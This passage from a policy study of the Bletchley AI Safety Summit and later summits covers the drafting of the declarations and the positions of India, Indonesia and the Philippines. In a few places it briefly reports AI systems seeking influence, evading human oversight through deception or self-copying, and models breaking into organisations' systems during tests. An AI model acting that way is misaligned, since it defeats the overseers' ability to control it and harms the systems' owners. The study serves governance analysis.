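Nearly all of these changes softened the draft. The biggest was the removal of its description of AI systems that seek influence for themselves, one of the two routes to loss of control in the British discussion paper. The final text has only a vague reference to alignment. It also no longer ranks misuse and control as the most significant frontier risks. The word "catastrophic" stayed, but "dangerous" was removed. In its press release of 1 November, the UK government still described the capabilities of the most powerful systems as "potentially dangerous", where the Declaration has "potentially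 harmful".

The public record does not show who asked for these changes. Milligan and Deutsch reported that the European Commission wanted the text to fit its own AI legislation and to cover loss of control over advanced systems, so the Commission is not an obvious source of the softer wording on control. The request might have come from any of the eight states, from China, from the United States or from a company. It is also unclear whether Britain included the development clauses from the start or other governments added them. Milligan and Deutsch mentioned the draft's passage on AI's opportunities in health, education and clean energy, but nothing on the digital divide or capacity building. The only known remark on the drafting from any of the eight states is a complaint by Indonesia.

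The European Union's procedure is much better documented. In the Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the negotiations and endorse the communiqué* (2023), the Council's secretariat asked EU governments on 27 October to vote yes or no by 17:00 on 30 October. They could attach statements, but the form gave them no option to amend the text. All of them voted in favour, according to the Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2023). The 21 EU members without a delegation at Bletchley therefore had a formal vote on whether the Union would endorse the Declaration. African, Asian and Latin American countries outside the summit had no comparable vote, because the European Union is the only regional organisation on the Declaration's list.

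The Declaration's wording was final a week before the summit, so nothing a minister said at Bletchley could have changed it. It also does not summarise the roundtables, because most of them had not yet taken place when the government published it. Ministers who talked about access or present harms in the statements covered in later sections may have been raising points that the negotiators had left out.

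### What "signing" meant

British documents use different words for what the countries did. The press release of 1 November describes countries as "agreeing" to the Declaration and "endorsing" it, while in the same release Donelan called it an agreement "signed by attendees". The Chair's Summary says countries "agreed to" it, and the statement published by the UK Parliament a week later says it was "signed by 28 governments". The Declaration itself has no signatures, and the heading above its list of countries describes them only as "represented".

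The Declaration is not legally binding. It has none of the usual features of a treaty, such as ratification, a date of entry into force, a way to settle disputes or a penalty for breaking it. The Council of the European Union expressly treated it as a "non-binding instrument". That is the EU's own classification, but nothing in the text suggests that other governments took on legal obligations.

The Declaration also provided no money. The £80 million programme for AI in Africa was separate, and agreeing to the Declaration did not qualify a country for it. Because the programme was for Africa, Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia and the Philippines could not expect much from it.

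Governments that agreed to the Declaration did accept some political commitments. The UK government wrote in the Chair's Summary that the Declaration "committed countries" to work together on a shared scientific understanding of the risks, though the Declaration itself uses the slightly softer verb "resolve". The governments also said they looked forward to meeting again in 2024. Milligan and Deutsch had reported that Britain wanted follow-up meetings every six months, but the final text has no such schedule.

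Agreeing to the declaration therefore placed few practical demands on a government and mainly limited what it could credibly say afterwards. A minister from one of the eight states who dismissed catastrophic risk as fantasy would have contradicted a text that the minister's own government had just accepted. But a minister could call that risk a lower priority than jobs, fraud or access to computing power without contradicting the text.

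### The eight states and the later summits

If governments give up little by endorsing such texts, they should be willing to endorse quite different ones. The next three summits, in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, provide a rough test of this because each produced a declaration with its own emphasis.

| State | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul ministers 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
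|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rwanda | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chile | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Philippines | Yes | Yes | Not on the official list of 11 February | Yes |
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Seoul had separate texts for leaders and ministers. The leaders' text, which Australia's Department of Industry reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), covers ten countries and the European Union. These are the same governments that agreed on safety testing at Bletchley, so the eight states were again not among them.

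The ministers' text was open to more countries. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists 27 countries and the European Union. Brazil, China and Ireland, which had all agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, are missing, while Mexico and New Zealand were new. Brazil may have objected to the text, or it may have sent no minister to the session.

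The Seoul ministers went further on frontier risk than the Bletchley text. They recognised that models could pose severe risks by helping people make chemical or biological weapons. They also mentioned models that might evade human oversight through deception or by copying themselves without permission. This is much closer to the language removed from the Bletchley draft. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries would work together on thresholds for such risks. Seven of the eight states endorsed these positions six months after Bletchley.

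In the same text, the ministers also said they were committed to AI education and capacity building, and recognised a need to strengthen joint research and training with developing countries. This is firmer than the "welcome" in the Bletchley text, but it still came without money or a timetable.

At the Paris summit, the emphasis moved to access. The first priority in the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), published by the French president's office, is to make AI more accessible to reduce digital divides. The participants commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits' work on safety, but the statement does not mention frontier AI or catastrophic harm. A footnote names nine founding members of a new platform for public interest AI, including India, Kenya, Nigeria and Chile. Joining a platform meant to support projects is probably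 better evidence of a government's interests than signing the statement.

The French version of the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. The Philippines is not among them, but the list was not final. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that more countries might sign within hours, and two days after the Paris summit, Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) gave a total of 61. It is unclear whether the Philippines was one of the additions.

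The New Delhi text, from the summit India hosted, went furthest in this direction. Its first theme is the affordability of AI and access to it, and it never uses the word "safety". In a passage on "secure and trusted AI", the participants recognised the importance of security and of voluntary measures led by industry. They used the word "voluntary" ten times. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund as endorsers. Nigeria is on neither this list nor an earlier one from the Embassy of India, Belgrade (2026), which had three fewer countries.

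Governments again prepared these texts in advance. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft of the New Delhi text, already describes the participants as having "gathered" there but leaves the number of countries blank.

Five of the eight states endorsed all four texts, and the other three are each missing from a different list of endorsers. Seven of the eight accepted the Seoul text's detailed warnings about severe risks. Six of those seven later accepted a New Delhi text that doesn't contain the word "safety", so their endorsements don't show which of the two texts they prefer.

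But governments did not endorse summit declarations automatically. Britain and the United States both declined to sign in Paris, although both later endorsed the New Delhi text. A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, by then the British prime minister, told reporters that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest". Since governments could refuse, the eight states' agreement at Bletchley is reasonable evidence that they found nothing in the Declaration unacceptable, including the sentence on catastrophic harm. Their ministers' statements are better evidence of what they wanted.

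## India: user harm, accountability and a coalition of nations

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's minister of state for electronics and information technology, spoke at the opening plenary on 1 November. There seems to be no public transcript, so this section relies on three written versions of the speech. ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023) is a report by the news agency ANI, and The Morung Express' *We should not let AI spread misinformation* (2023) is by another agency, IANS. Keekli's *AI Safety Summit 2023* appears to reproduce the Indian ministry's press release. IndiaAI's *Here are the key takeaways of the UK AI Safety Summit 2023*, on the Indian government's AI portal, includes one of the same quotations almost word for word.

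| | ANI | IANS | Ministry's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up India's digital economy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What went wrong with social media | Toxicity, misinformation, "weaponisation" | The same | Toxicity, misinformation |
| Who should answer for user harm | "those who use the platform" | Platforms | Not stated |
| Who should shape technology and its rules | A coalition of nations | A coalition of nations | A coalition of nations |
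| Objection to the phrase "AI for good" | Yes | No | No |

ANI's wording on user harm is probably a mistake, because it would make a platform's users responsible for the damage. The IANS version fits much better with Chandrasekhar's call the next day for "accountability for platforms" (IndiaAI, 2023).

### The argument of the speech

Chandrasekhar described AI mainly as an opportunity. He called it a "kinetic enabler" of the digital economy, meaning roughly that it speeds up existing growth. Both agencies quoted him as saying that India's digital economy was growing two and a half to three times as fast as the rest of its GDP.

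Chandrasekhar based his case for regulation on social media. He said that governments had let innovation get ahead of regulation over the previous 10 to 15 years, which had led to toxicity and misinformation on the internet, and he did not want them to do the same with AI. He was asking for more regulation than the host, Sunak, who had said that Britain would not rush to regulate. Chandrasekhar was thinking of harms that governments had been watching for a decade, while Sunak was thinking of abilities that nobody had seen yet.

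"User harm" was Chandrasekhar's term for injury to people who use online platforms or AI. He wanted a new system that held platforms accountable for this harm, whether it came from AI or the rest of the internet. His ministry had already drafted such a law, the Digital India Act. In India Education Diary's *Minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar to participate in two-day “AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a preview of his visit, the ministry repeated his earlier summary of its principle, that people could use technology for any purpose but it must not cause harm. He expected at least a billion Indians to be online by 2025 or 2026 and thought the government was responsible for keeping them safe from the misuse of AI on social media.

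This approach suits fraud, deepfakes and online abuse quite well, because a court or regulator has some chance of connecting an injury to a user and a company. It suits frontier risks less well, because most victims of a biological attack would never have used the model that helped the attacker, and no company could pay for the damage. If the attacker had downloaded an open model and run it privately, there might be no platform to hold accountable. A government worried about such cases has to act before the harm occurs, for example by testing models, and none of the three versions of the speech mentions testing.

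Chandrasekhar's last main point was that "a coalition of nations rather than just one or two countries" should shape technology and the institutions that regulate it. He said the prime minister, Narendra Modi, had argued this for years. Chandrasekhar did not name the one or two countries. In the ministry's version, he added that these institutions should be "less episodic and much more sustained"; in ANI's, he said only that an institutional framework is "a lot more sustainable". The ministry's wording makes more sense, and could be a mild criticism of relying on occasional summits. The call for sustained institutions also helped India's own plans, because the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which India would host in December, was a standing organisation.

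The coalition's membership was less clear. After meeting the Dutch minister Alexandra van Huffelen, Chandrasekhar called for a consensus on the do's and don'ts of AI "among democratic nations", according to Inc42 (2023). That wording would exclude China, which had just agreed to the Declaration alongside India. His ministry's preview referred to "like-minded nations", and two days later he spoke of the whole world.

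Only the ANI report includes Chandrasekhar's objection to "AI for good", which it quotes directly. "Words like AI for good are something I don't understand," he said, and asked whether there was an AI for bad. He added that technology must always be for the good. The phrase echoed one of the host's five objectives, but his own ministry had also used it, announcing that his talks at Bletchley would centre on "AI for Good", so he was probably not attacking the British. He seems to have meant that doing good, or at least no harm, should be a minimum requirement for every AI product, not just for a special class of worthy projects. He is unlikely to have meant that nobody would use AI for bad purposes, since he was due to discuss such uses later that day.

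### The closed sessions

According to the ministry's preview, Chandrasekhar would join the first-day roundtable on misuse, which covered biosecurity and cybersecurity. He may well have attended, but the sources mention only the plan. The UK government's summary of the roundtable calls for joint work on testing. It does not attribute views to individual participants, so it does not show whether Chandrasekhar agreed that frontier models already made biological or cyber attacks slightly easier.

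IndiaAI reported that Abhishek Singh, the head of the government's National e-Governance Division, also attended the Bletchley summit, so India could in principle have followed two roundtables at once.

The second day is better documented because IndiaAI described it afterwards. Chandrasekhar took part in two ministerial sessions, one on a shared understanding of frontier risks and future collaboration, and one on the opportunities of AI. In the session on opportunities, he spoke of using AI and other technology to improve public services. The ministry had said in advance that he would present India's view of disinformation and electoral security. IndiaAI's account doesn't mention either subject, although Donelan's session that day covered election deepfakes.

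He also held separate meetings with ministers from Britain, Australia, the Netherlands and Ireland. He and Viscount Camrose, the British minister for AI, discussed user harm and promised to work together on it in the coming months. He discussed skilled workers, semiconductors and cybersecurity with Ed Husic of Australia, and told Husic that since the G20 summit in New Delhi the world had increasingly recognised the technological potential of India and the Global South. This is the only reference to the Global South in the accounts of his two days, and it is about what these countries can offer. Nothing in those accounts suggests that he asked for money, computing power or access to models on their behalf.

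IndiaAI quoted him as speaking for India "in its capacity as the chair" of GPAI, but Japan was the lead chair for 2023 and India did not take over until 2024.

### "Demonised" technology and four kinds of harm

Back in Delhi on 3 November, Chandrasekhar told reporters that India had taken "a slightly different position from most countries there", according to a Press Trust of India report in LatestLY (2023). He said that growing its AI industry and startups was as important to India as safety, and that it would not pursue one at the expense of the other. He also said that AI "should not be demonised to a point where we are regulated out of existence".

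Chandrasekhar may have exaggerated the difference. The Declaration encourages governments to consider "pro-innovation" regulation, and Sunak was also promising jobs and investment. But the host treated safety as the condition for benefits, while Chandrasekhar treated the two as equal goals.

It is also uncertain whether he gave this warning at Bletchley, since none of the three versions of the plenary speech contains it. DT Next's *After UK, India summit to pave the way for global framework*, an IANS report of the same briefing, has him saying that India had "proposed" at the summit that technology should not be demonised. Storyboard18's *Rajeev Chandrasekhar, MoS IT, cautions against creating a narrative that demonises AI* (2023) reports that in December he again recalled telling the summit that countries were correcting too much. He could have said so in a closed session, but the evidence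 is his own recollection.

At the briefing he listed four kinds of harm from AI: workforce disruption, loss of privacy, harms that are not crimes, and weaponisation and crime. The last overlaps with what the British called misuse, and the others are present harms. He did not list loss of control, and a remark from the following month may explain why. ANI reported him as saying that AI in its current form was largely task-oriented and could not handle situations that called for logic and reasoning, a belief that would have given him little reason to worry about a system evading its operators. He also said he saw no threat to jobs, although he had named workforce disruption as a concern weeks earlier.

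Chandrasekhar's most original point was that if India judged a model "safe and trusted", the rest of the world should be able to accept that judgement. He said it was not enough for the United States, Europe and India each to have their own framework. He also argued on commercial grounds that, until there was a global framework, everyone working in AI would face uncertainty about what each country would do next. A global framework matters especially to a country that wants to export AI products, because without one a startup in Bengaluru could have to satisfy a different regulator in every market.

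Other countries would likewise accept India's judgement only if they trusted its testers and methods, and India had no part in the Bletchley testing agreement. Chandrasekhar said that the 28 countries had agreed to closer scrutiny of safety and now had to discuss how to do it. He expected that discussion at the GPAI summit in Delhi, where India would build on the points he had presented in Britain, according to Das (2023) in *Don't demonize AI, says minister after UK summit*.

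The agencies differed on what he expected from the next AI summit, in South Korea. In the Press Trust's version, the world would have "some kind of idea" of a framework by then. IANS quoted him as saying "we will have the global framework in place". Reporters asked why there should be a consensus on AI when there was none on cybersecurity. He conceded that cybersecurity had no overall legal framework, only some protocols for cooperation between national response teams, but said governments did not want to make the same mistake again. The ministers who met in Seoul did not create a global system for approving models.

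### Early regulation and light regulation

At the briefing on 3 November, Chandrasekhar said that innovation must not get ahead of regulation and that governments must not regulate technology out of existence. These positions can be consistent, because the first concerns when rules are made and the second concerns how strict they are. A government could make companies liable for harm before a technology is in wide use and still let them release whatever they like. The principle of the Digital India Act was of this kind, and it was general enough to cover products not yet invented, so innovation was unlikely to get ahead of it.

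Taken literally, though, the demand that innovation never get ahead of regulation is much stricter. The British government argued that developers cannot predict what a new model will be able to do. If so, nobody can write specific rules for its abilities in advance, and regulators would have to hold back every new model until they understood it. That is close to what Chandrasekhar feared, so his position works only if the early rules are general.

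It is less clear how his other proposal, deciding which models are "safe and trusted", fits in. This sounds like a form of approval, which usually has to come before release. Approval would probably cost a startup more than liability would, since even harmless products would need testing. The burden would be smaller if governments tested only the most capable models, as the group at Bletchley planned, but he did not say which models he meant or what would happen to one that failed.

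In December he still held both views. At a conference in Bengaluru, he warned against demonising AI and called for a global regulatory framework. But he said that governments "must move away from light touch regulation" and that the time for self-regulation had passed months or even years earlier, Storyboard18 reported. His complaint about over-regulation was therefore a fair warning about proportion rather than a plea to leave companies alone, but it didn't specify how much regulation would be too much.

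### Digital public infrastructure

None of the reports and official accounts mentions Chandrasekhar discussing digital public infrastructure at Bletchley. His closest remark, in the session on opportunities, was about AI and public services. He might have used India's identity and payment systems as examples there, and a short official summary could easily have left them out. But India had made this infrastructure a theme of its G20 presidency that year, so its ministry would have had good reason to report it if he had promoted it.

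Modi made the argument two weeks later, telling an online meeting of developing countries that new technology should not widen the gap between North and South (PMIndia, *PM's Opening Remarks during the 2nd Voice of Global South Summit*). He then spoke about using AI responsibly and, immediately afterwards, about the G20's framework for digital public infrastructure and a global repository of such systems. He said India was ready to share its capabilities with the entire Global South.

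On 22 November he told a virtual G20 meeting that the repository was complete, with more than 50 systems from 16 countries. He proposed a fund to help Global South countries build their own and promised an initial $25 million from India, according to PMIndia. In the same speech he called for global regulation of AI and warned about deepfakes. He wanted AI to "reach the people" and to be safe for society. Modi discussed the infrastructure and AI close together in both speeches, but he did not yet present one as a model for the other.

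Kaur (2023), in *India Plans To Build Sovereign AI Infrastructure*, connected India's record in digital infrastructure with Chandrasekhar's recent statement that India "must have our own sovereign AI". He had said that an AI industry in India driven by Google, Meta and Indian companies was not enough. Das (2023), in *India seeks consensus in GPAI Summit talks*, reported that on 11 December Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister above Chandrasekhar, said India hoped to use the GPAI declaration to pitch a model similar to digital public infrastructure that other countries could adopt.

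At the opening of the GPAI summit on 12 December, six weeks after Bletchley, Chandrasekhar said India would use AI in health care, agriculture and translation "as a natural expansion of an India-DPI framework of solutions", according to India Education Diary's *Three-Day GPAI Summit concluded today at Bharat Mandapam!* (2023).

Under this approach, the state, or a body it trusts, provides a shared layer and businesses compete on top of it. In payments, the shared layer is UPI. In AI, it would be computing power, data sets and perhaps models that no small company could afford alone. *India will follow a DPI-like approach for artificial intelligence* (Mishra, 2024) reports that the Indian government adopted this approach more formally in July 2024, when Vaishnaw promised a public platform for such resources.

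The comparison is weaker for computing power, which costs more to share than software. Once engineers have written payment software, another country can copy it quite cheaply, so a repository of designs is useful. However, two startups cannot use the same chip at full capacity at the same time. India could offer other countries its data standards and language tools much as it offered UPI, but somebody would have to keep paying for any computing power it shared.

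### The Global Partnership summit in December 2023

In one respect, Modi's opening speech at the GPAI summit was closer to the British framing than anything on record from Chandrasekhar at Bletchley. Modi said AI could be the greatest tool of development in the 21st century, but could also play the greatest part in "destroying" it. He warned of terrorists getting AI tools and AI-equipped weapons, and of deepfakes, data theft and cyber-attacks. In PMIndia's *PM's address at the inauguration of GPAI Summit 2023* (2023), he called for a global framework on the ethical use of AI that would include "protocols for testing and deployment of high-risk or frontier AI tools". He wanted countries to finish it within a fixed time.

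These are dangers of misuse, and Modi did not describe AI escaping human control. He spent more of the speech on development. He said that unequal access to technology had made societies more unequal in the previous century, and that the world should not repeat this with AI. He announced a national mission to build computing capacity for startups and researchers. He asked the experts in the room how much testing a tool should have before release, whether software could watermark AI-generated material, and whether auditors could grade AI tools red, yellow or green by their capabilities.

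The ministers' declaration the next day included much less about dangers. GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) lists the risks as misinformation, unemployment, lack of transparency and fairness, and threats to intellectual property, personal data, human rights and democratic values. It does not mention terrorism or catastrophic harm, although the ministers acknowledged the Bletchley Declaration as a step towards working together. They set no deadline for a global framework, but pledged to keep working on regulations and standards within their "respective jurisdictions".

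India did better on access. The ministers supported its plan for projects to promote "equitable access" to computing power, data sets, algorithms, software and test facilities. This wording is much more specific than the Bletchley text. But they promised no money, and the declaration does not use the term "digital public infrastructure" despite Vaishnaw's pitch.

Chandrasekhar told reporters that the New Delhi Declaration sought to make AI and its benefits available to all countries, including the Global South, according to Rediff's *Global Partnership on AI Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023). The text refers instead to "low and middle-income countries" and supports building skills and infrastructure among them. His summary was broadly fair but somewhat overstated how much the members had agreed to do.

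### What lasted until the New Delhi summit of 2026

India still presented AI as an opportunity at its own summit in February 2026. *PM Modi inaugurates India AI Impact Summit 2026* (narendramodi.in, 2026) quotes Modi as saying that India sees in AI "opportunity and the blueprint of tomorrow". He also called for a collective resolve on "AI for Global Common Good", a slogan very like the one Chandrasekhar had said he didn't understand.

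Access was more prominent at the 2026 New Delhi summit than it had been in India's statements at Bletchley. In the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026), participants put affordability first and took note of a voluntary charter on spreading AI resources and a platform for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another. Like the G20 repository, the platform is designed to let one country reuse what another has built. However, the declaration refers only to "digital infrastructure", without the word "public".

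Of Chandrasekhar's 2023 concerns, user harm is the least reflected in the New Delhi text. His formula that year was openness, safety, trust and accountability. The text has plenty about trust and mentions open-source applications favourably, but the words "safety", "accountability" and "harm" do not appear in it. He had wanted the law to hold platforms responsible, whereas the participants favoured voluntary measures by industry, alongside "appropriate policy frameworks".

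The design of the summit is better evidence of what its host wanted than a text that so many countries could accept. The Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, described India's approach as "techno-legal", which means building rules into technical systems so that compliance is not a separate task. It regarded this as a way to avoid regulations that might stifle innovation. Chandrasekhar had said governments must leave a "light touch" approach behind, but Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami, researchers at the Indian organisation IT for Change, told the journalist Saumya Kalia that India's own "light touch" approach had let technology companies build surveillance empires without safeguards.

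Balaraman Ravindran, who co-chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, disputed the view that India had dropped safety in a podcast, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026). The summit also had a session on how developing economies could shape AI safety and standards through collective action (NeGD, *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, 2026). In July 2026 an Indian minister told a United Nations meeting in Geneva that India wanted an AI future that was "safe, secure, trustworthy, and inclusive" (IANS, *India remains committed to shape safe AI future*, 2026). India therefore still used the language of safety in its diplomacy, and the idea of a coalition survived, though by then its members were mostly agreeing to voluntary measures.

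The coalition had still not addressed the pace of frontier AI development by September 2026, when leaders of the BRICS group of emerging economies met in New Delhi. Their declaration covered access, safety and security but set no restraint on frontier AI, according to *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (Mithun MK, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that summer that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Mithun MK argued that countries without frontier laboratories deserve a say before they have to absorb the disruption, and proposed that India press for independent evaluators inside the leading companies and for agreed capability levels that would trigger more testing or a temporary halt.

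## Indonesia and the Philippines: wider membership, technology transfer and shared standards

Chandrasekhar wanted a coalition of nations to shape AI but was inconsistent about which nations it would include. Nezar Patria, Indonesia's deputy minister of communication and informatics, wanted to invite all nations.

Patria's remarks at Bletchley are fairly well documented. Indonesia's national news agency, ANTARA, reported two written statements that reached Jakarta on 2 and 3 November, and the ministry's magazine printed a fuller account later that month. These accounts all originate with the Indonesian government, so they show what Indonesia wanted people to know about its position, but not how other delegates responded.

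### Indonesia's first statement: harms and duties

Patria made the first statement on 1 November, the opening day. According to ANTARA (2023), he said AI could pose several threats to humanity if people did not anticipate them. His examples, though, were all present harms: faulty algorithms, human bias, deepfakes, phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords or money), copyright and other legal problems, job losses and breaches of data privacy.

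The ministry's Indonesian-language magazine, *Kominfo Next* (2023), has a slightly different version, in which Patria also connected unpredictable progress in AI with critical threats. He blamed a lack of confidence, planning and good intentions in how people use the technology. This is the closest he came to the British argument that nobody can foresee what new models will do, but he was talking about people's conduct, while the British were also worried about the training process. The magazine's sentence is awkward and may be a translation from English, so it is weak evidence of a concern about frontier AI.

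Patria also asked for AI security that would protect the integrity, confidentiality and availability of data, which are the standard aims of information security. The Indonesian word he used, *keamanan*, can mean either safety or security. A system can keep its data secure and still tell a user how to make a weapon, so Indonesia and Britain may have agreed that "AI safety" was important while meaning partly different things by it.

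He then asked everyone who develops or uses AI to take responsibility for it, plan for the short, medium and long term, and consider its effects throughout its life cycle. He also asked countries to set up an inclusive global platform for regular discussion of how AI is developing and how people use it. Finally, he asked people to use AI with good intentions and not to cause harm.

Patria addressed the first request to developers and users together, whereas the Declaration gives frontier developers a particularly strong responsibility for safety and Chandrasekhar wanted to hold platforms accountable. Sharing responsibility is fair in principle, since careless users can do damage even with a safe tool, but a duty that everyone shares is hard to enforce. The third request is weaker still, because the people most likely to misuse AI are unlikely to listen to an appeal for good intentions.

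Patria ended by thanking Britain for organising the first international forum on AI safety. He said Indonesia believed the summit would encourage cooperation "among invited countries and stakeholders", but the next day he asked why more had not been invited.

### The second statement: who takes part and who gets the technology

The second statement was much more critical of how the summit worked. In the other ANTARA report, Patria proposed that governments invite all countries to discuss how to word communiqués. He also made three recommendations:

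- affirmative action to develop AI in developing countries, through wider global cooperation, partnerships between global companies and local industry, a narrower digital divide and the transfer of AI technology;
- more countries at the AI Safety Summit, which he thought would follow if it became a global platform like the meetings of the United Nations or the G20;
- respect for differences between countries in their role, capacity and outlook on AI.

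He said Indonesia especially supported South-South cooperation, meaning cooperation among developing countries themselves.

*Kominfo Next* places much of this in a ministerial session on 2 November about frontier risks and future collaboration. Patria organised his remarks there around "policy, platform and people". Policy should benefit everyone and provide a basis for closing the digital divide and transferring technology. The platform would be an inclusive multilateral forum where all parties could state their worries openly, and "people" meant training. He also said that understanding and reducing the risks was the only way to prepare for AI's future, a position close to Donelan's. He therefore accepted the summit's subject, but wanted more countries to discuss it and poorer ones to get some of the technology.

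In a separate session on public services, Patria described Indonesia's AI projects. The government had an AI-based system for finding and countering disinformation, and was adding software that analyses ordinary language. The health ministry planned to use AI on large collections of health data, and a scholarship programme taught civil servants and private-sector workers to use AI-based systems. The disinformation system would be useful with an election three months away, although the government could also use it to label criticism as disinformation. None of these projects required Indonesia to have its own frontier model.

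### Drafting with every country

Britain had circulated its draft to those attending and published the agreed text on 1 November, the day before Patria spoke in the ministers' session, so his proposal could only affect later texts. If Britain had followed it from the start, it would have had to send the draft to all 193 members of the United Nations, or at least let them comment. Most of them are developing countries, so the text would probably have used a firmer verb than "welcome" for help with AI capacity. It is harder to guess what would have happened to the sentence on catastrophic harm.

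Britain had wanted a small meeting to keep the discussion focused. Clifford told MPs on 8 November that speed was another reason. He said companies would release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much as GPT-4, then the most advanced model behind ChatGPT (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Britain wanted countries to be talking before these models arrived, and had arranged the next summit for six months later instead of a year. Clifford said one concern about relying on the United Nations was that its processes "traditionally take a long time".

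He also indicated that the drafting had been difficult with only 28 countries. The definition of frontier AI was contentious at first, and Britain had to keep the text fairly general to find common ground between countries that included the United States and China. Including another 165 governments would probably have made agreement harder.

This is a good argument for using a small group to test next year's models, but a weaker one for limiting who could join a non-binding text like the Declaration. Since a smaller group discussed testing separately, Britain could in principle have opened the Declaration to every country, on a slower timetable, while that group continued its work.

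*Kominfo Next* also mentions a precedent, the recommendation on the ethics of AI adopted by the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Indonesia was using it as a reference for its own rules. UNESCO's members took about two years to agree on the text, from late 2019 to late 2021. The precedent therefore supports both sides, since it shows that nearly every government in the world can agree on a document about AI, but not in the few months that Britain had allowed itself.

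Patria's two models for a permanent platform, the United Nations and the G20, differ in membership. A UN meeting is open to every member state. The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, so a summit with its membership would have included fewer countries than Bletchley. Indonesia, India and Brazil would have kept their places, but the other five of the eight states, including Rwanda and the Philippines, would have lost theirs. Patria was probably thinking of the G20's standing, its regular meetings and its practice of negotiating a communiqué over many months.

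### Technology transfer and unequal capacity

Technology transfer means passing equipment, know-how or the right to use an invention to people who lack it, for instance through licences, joint ventures or training. Patria did not specify which AI technology he meant. Teaching engineers or giving universities time on powerful computers would hardly conflict with the host's aims, but handing over a full copy of a frontier model might, because the recipient could remove its safeguards.

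Clifford told the MPs that a similar dispute, about open-source models, had come up both in the drafting and at the roundtables. Supporters of open release argued that people should be able to inspect and adapt such powerful systems, and that a few American companies should not control them. Once a model is openly released, its developer can no longer decide who uses it, which would benefit an Indonesian startup but is also what worries opponents of open release.

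Taking the request seriously would also have required a summit about technology transfer, with governments such as Indonesia's in the same room as the companies and something for them to negotiate. Patria wanted global companies to work with local industry, but he seems to have made that appeal in the ministers' session on 2 November, which Clifford described as "country-only". The companies were meeting Sunak's group at the time. Even if they had been in the room, they could have declined, because Patria only proposed "urging" them to cooperate.

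Clifford acknowledged the problem. He spoke of "AI takers and AI makers", and said people at the summit had often asked where the Global South fitted in when so few companies could afford to train the largest models. He listed this among the big open questions. But none of the four main achievements he claimed for the summit (the Declaration, the scientific report, the testing agreement and two more summits) dealt with it.

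Patria's request to respect differences in capacity changed less, because the Declaration already allowed for national circumstances. The principle could also work against Indonesia. If each country's role depends on its capacity, the countries best able to test frontier models can reasonably claim that job for themselves, and the smaller group's statement used much the same reasoning. Patria answered that every country should have a chance to take part in the global discussion, whatever its capacity.

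Clifford told the MPs that China was left out of the small testing session because Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets. That reason fits Indonesia poorly, since Indonesians used Western models. He also mentioned shared values and long-standing security cooperation, which could explain Indonesia's absence, but he was answering a question about China.

Despite these complaints, Indonesia agreed to the Declaration. Patria described its four principles, that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible, as obligatory, though the text says only "should". He objected to how Britain had produced the document and to what it left out, but he seems to have been happy with what it contained.

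### Indonesia and the United Nations in 2026

Indonesia got a platform much like the one Patria had requested when the United Nations opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 July 2026. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN's telecommunications agency, quotes Secretary-General António Guterres as saying that the dialogue gave "every country a seat at the table" for the first time. Senior officials came from 108 member states, nearly four times as many countries as at Bletchley. But the dialogue opened more than two and a half years after Patria's request, and three further AI summits had taken place in the meantime, so Clifford had been right that the United Nations would be slow.

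Meutya Hafid, Indonesia's minister of communication and digital affairs, took much the same position in Geneva as Patria had in 2023. ANTARA reported that she opposed forcing identical rules on every country and wanted a flexible framework suited to each country's readiness. She also made the earlier request for technology more specific, asking for help with building capacity, technology partnerships, better access to cloud computing, models based on local languages, and financing open to all countries. She said developed nations should not be the only ones to profit from AI. Her main new theme was protecting children online, and on that issue she did want countries to harmonise their regulations.

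Indonesia has also worked outside forums open to everyone. In the same month, it took part in a Shanghai meeting as one of 29 founding members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to *At WAICO Founding States, Indonesia* (2026), a report by the national broadcaster RRI. China is also a founding member, and the United States and Britain are not among the countries RRI mentions. Airlangga Hartarto, Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, told the meeting that his country did not want to be a mere spectator or consumer of AI. Indonesia still wanted to help make AI, and was willing to pursue that in a group about the size of the one at Bletchley.

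### The Manila roundtable

The Philippine record is almost the reverse of Indonesia's, with a clear statement of what officials wanted before the summit but very little about what their minister did there.

The British embassy in Manila held its roundtable on 17 October 2023, two weeks before the summit. Participants came from business, universities and government, including the Department of Information and Communications Technology and the Department of Science and Technology. The UK government's press release is the main source, so the host chose which parts of the discussion to publish.

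The embassy described the coming summit as a meeting about misuse and loss of control. The activities that participants identified as important were rather different:

- training and new skills in AI;
- data literacy and transparency;
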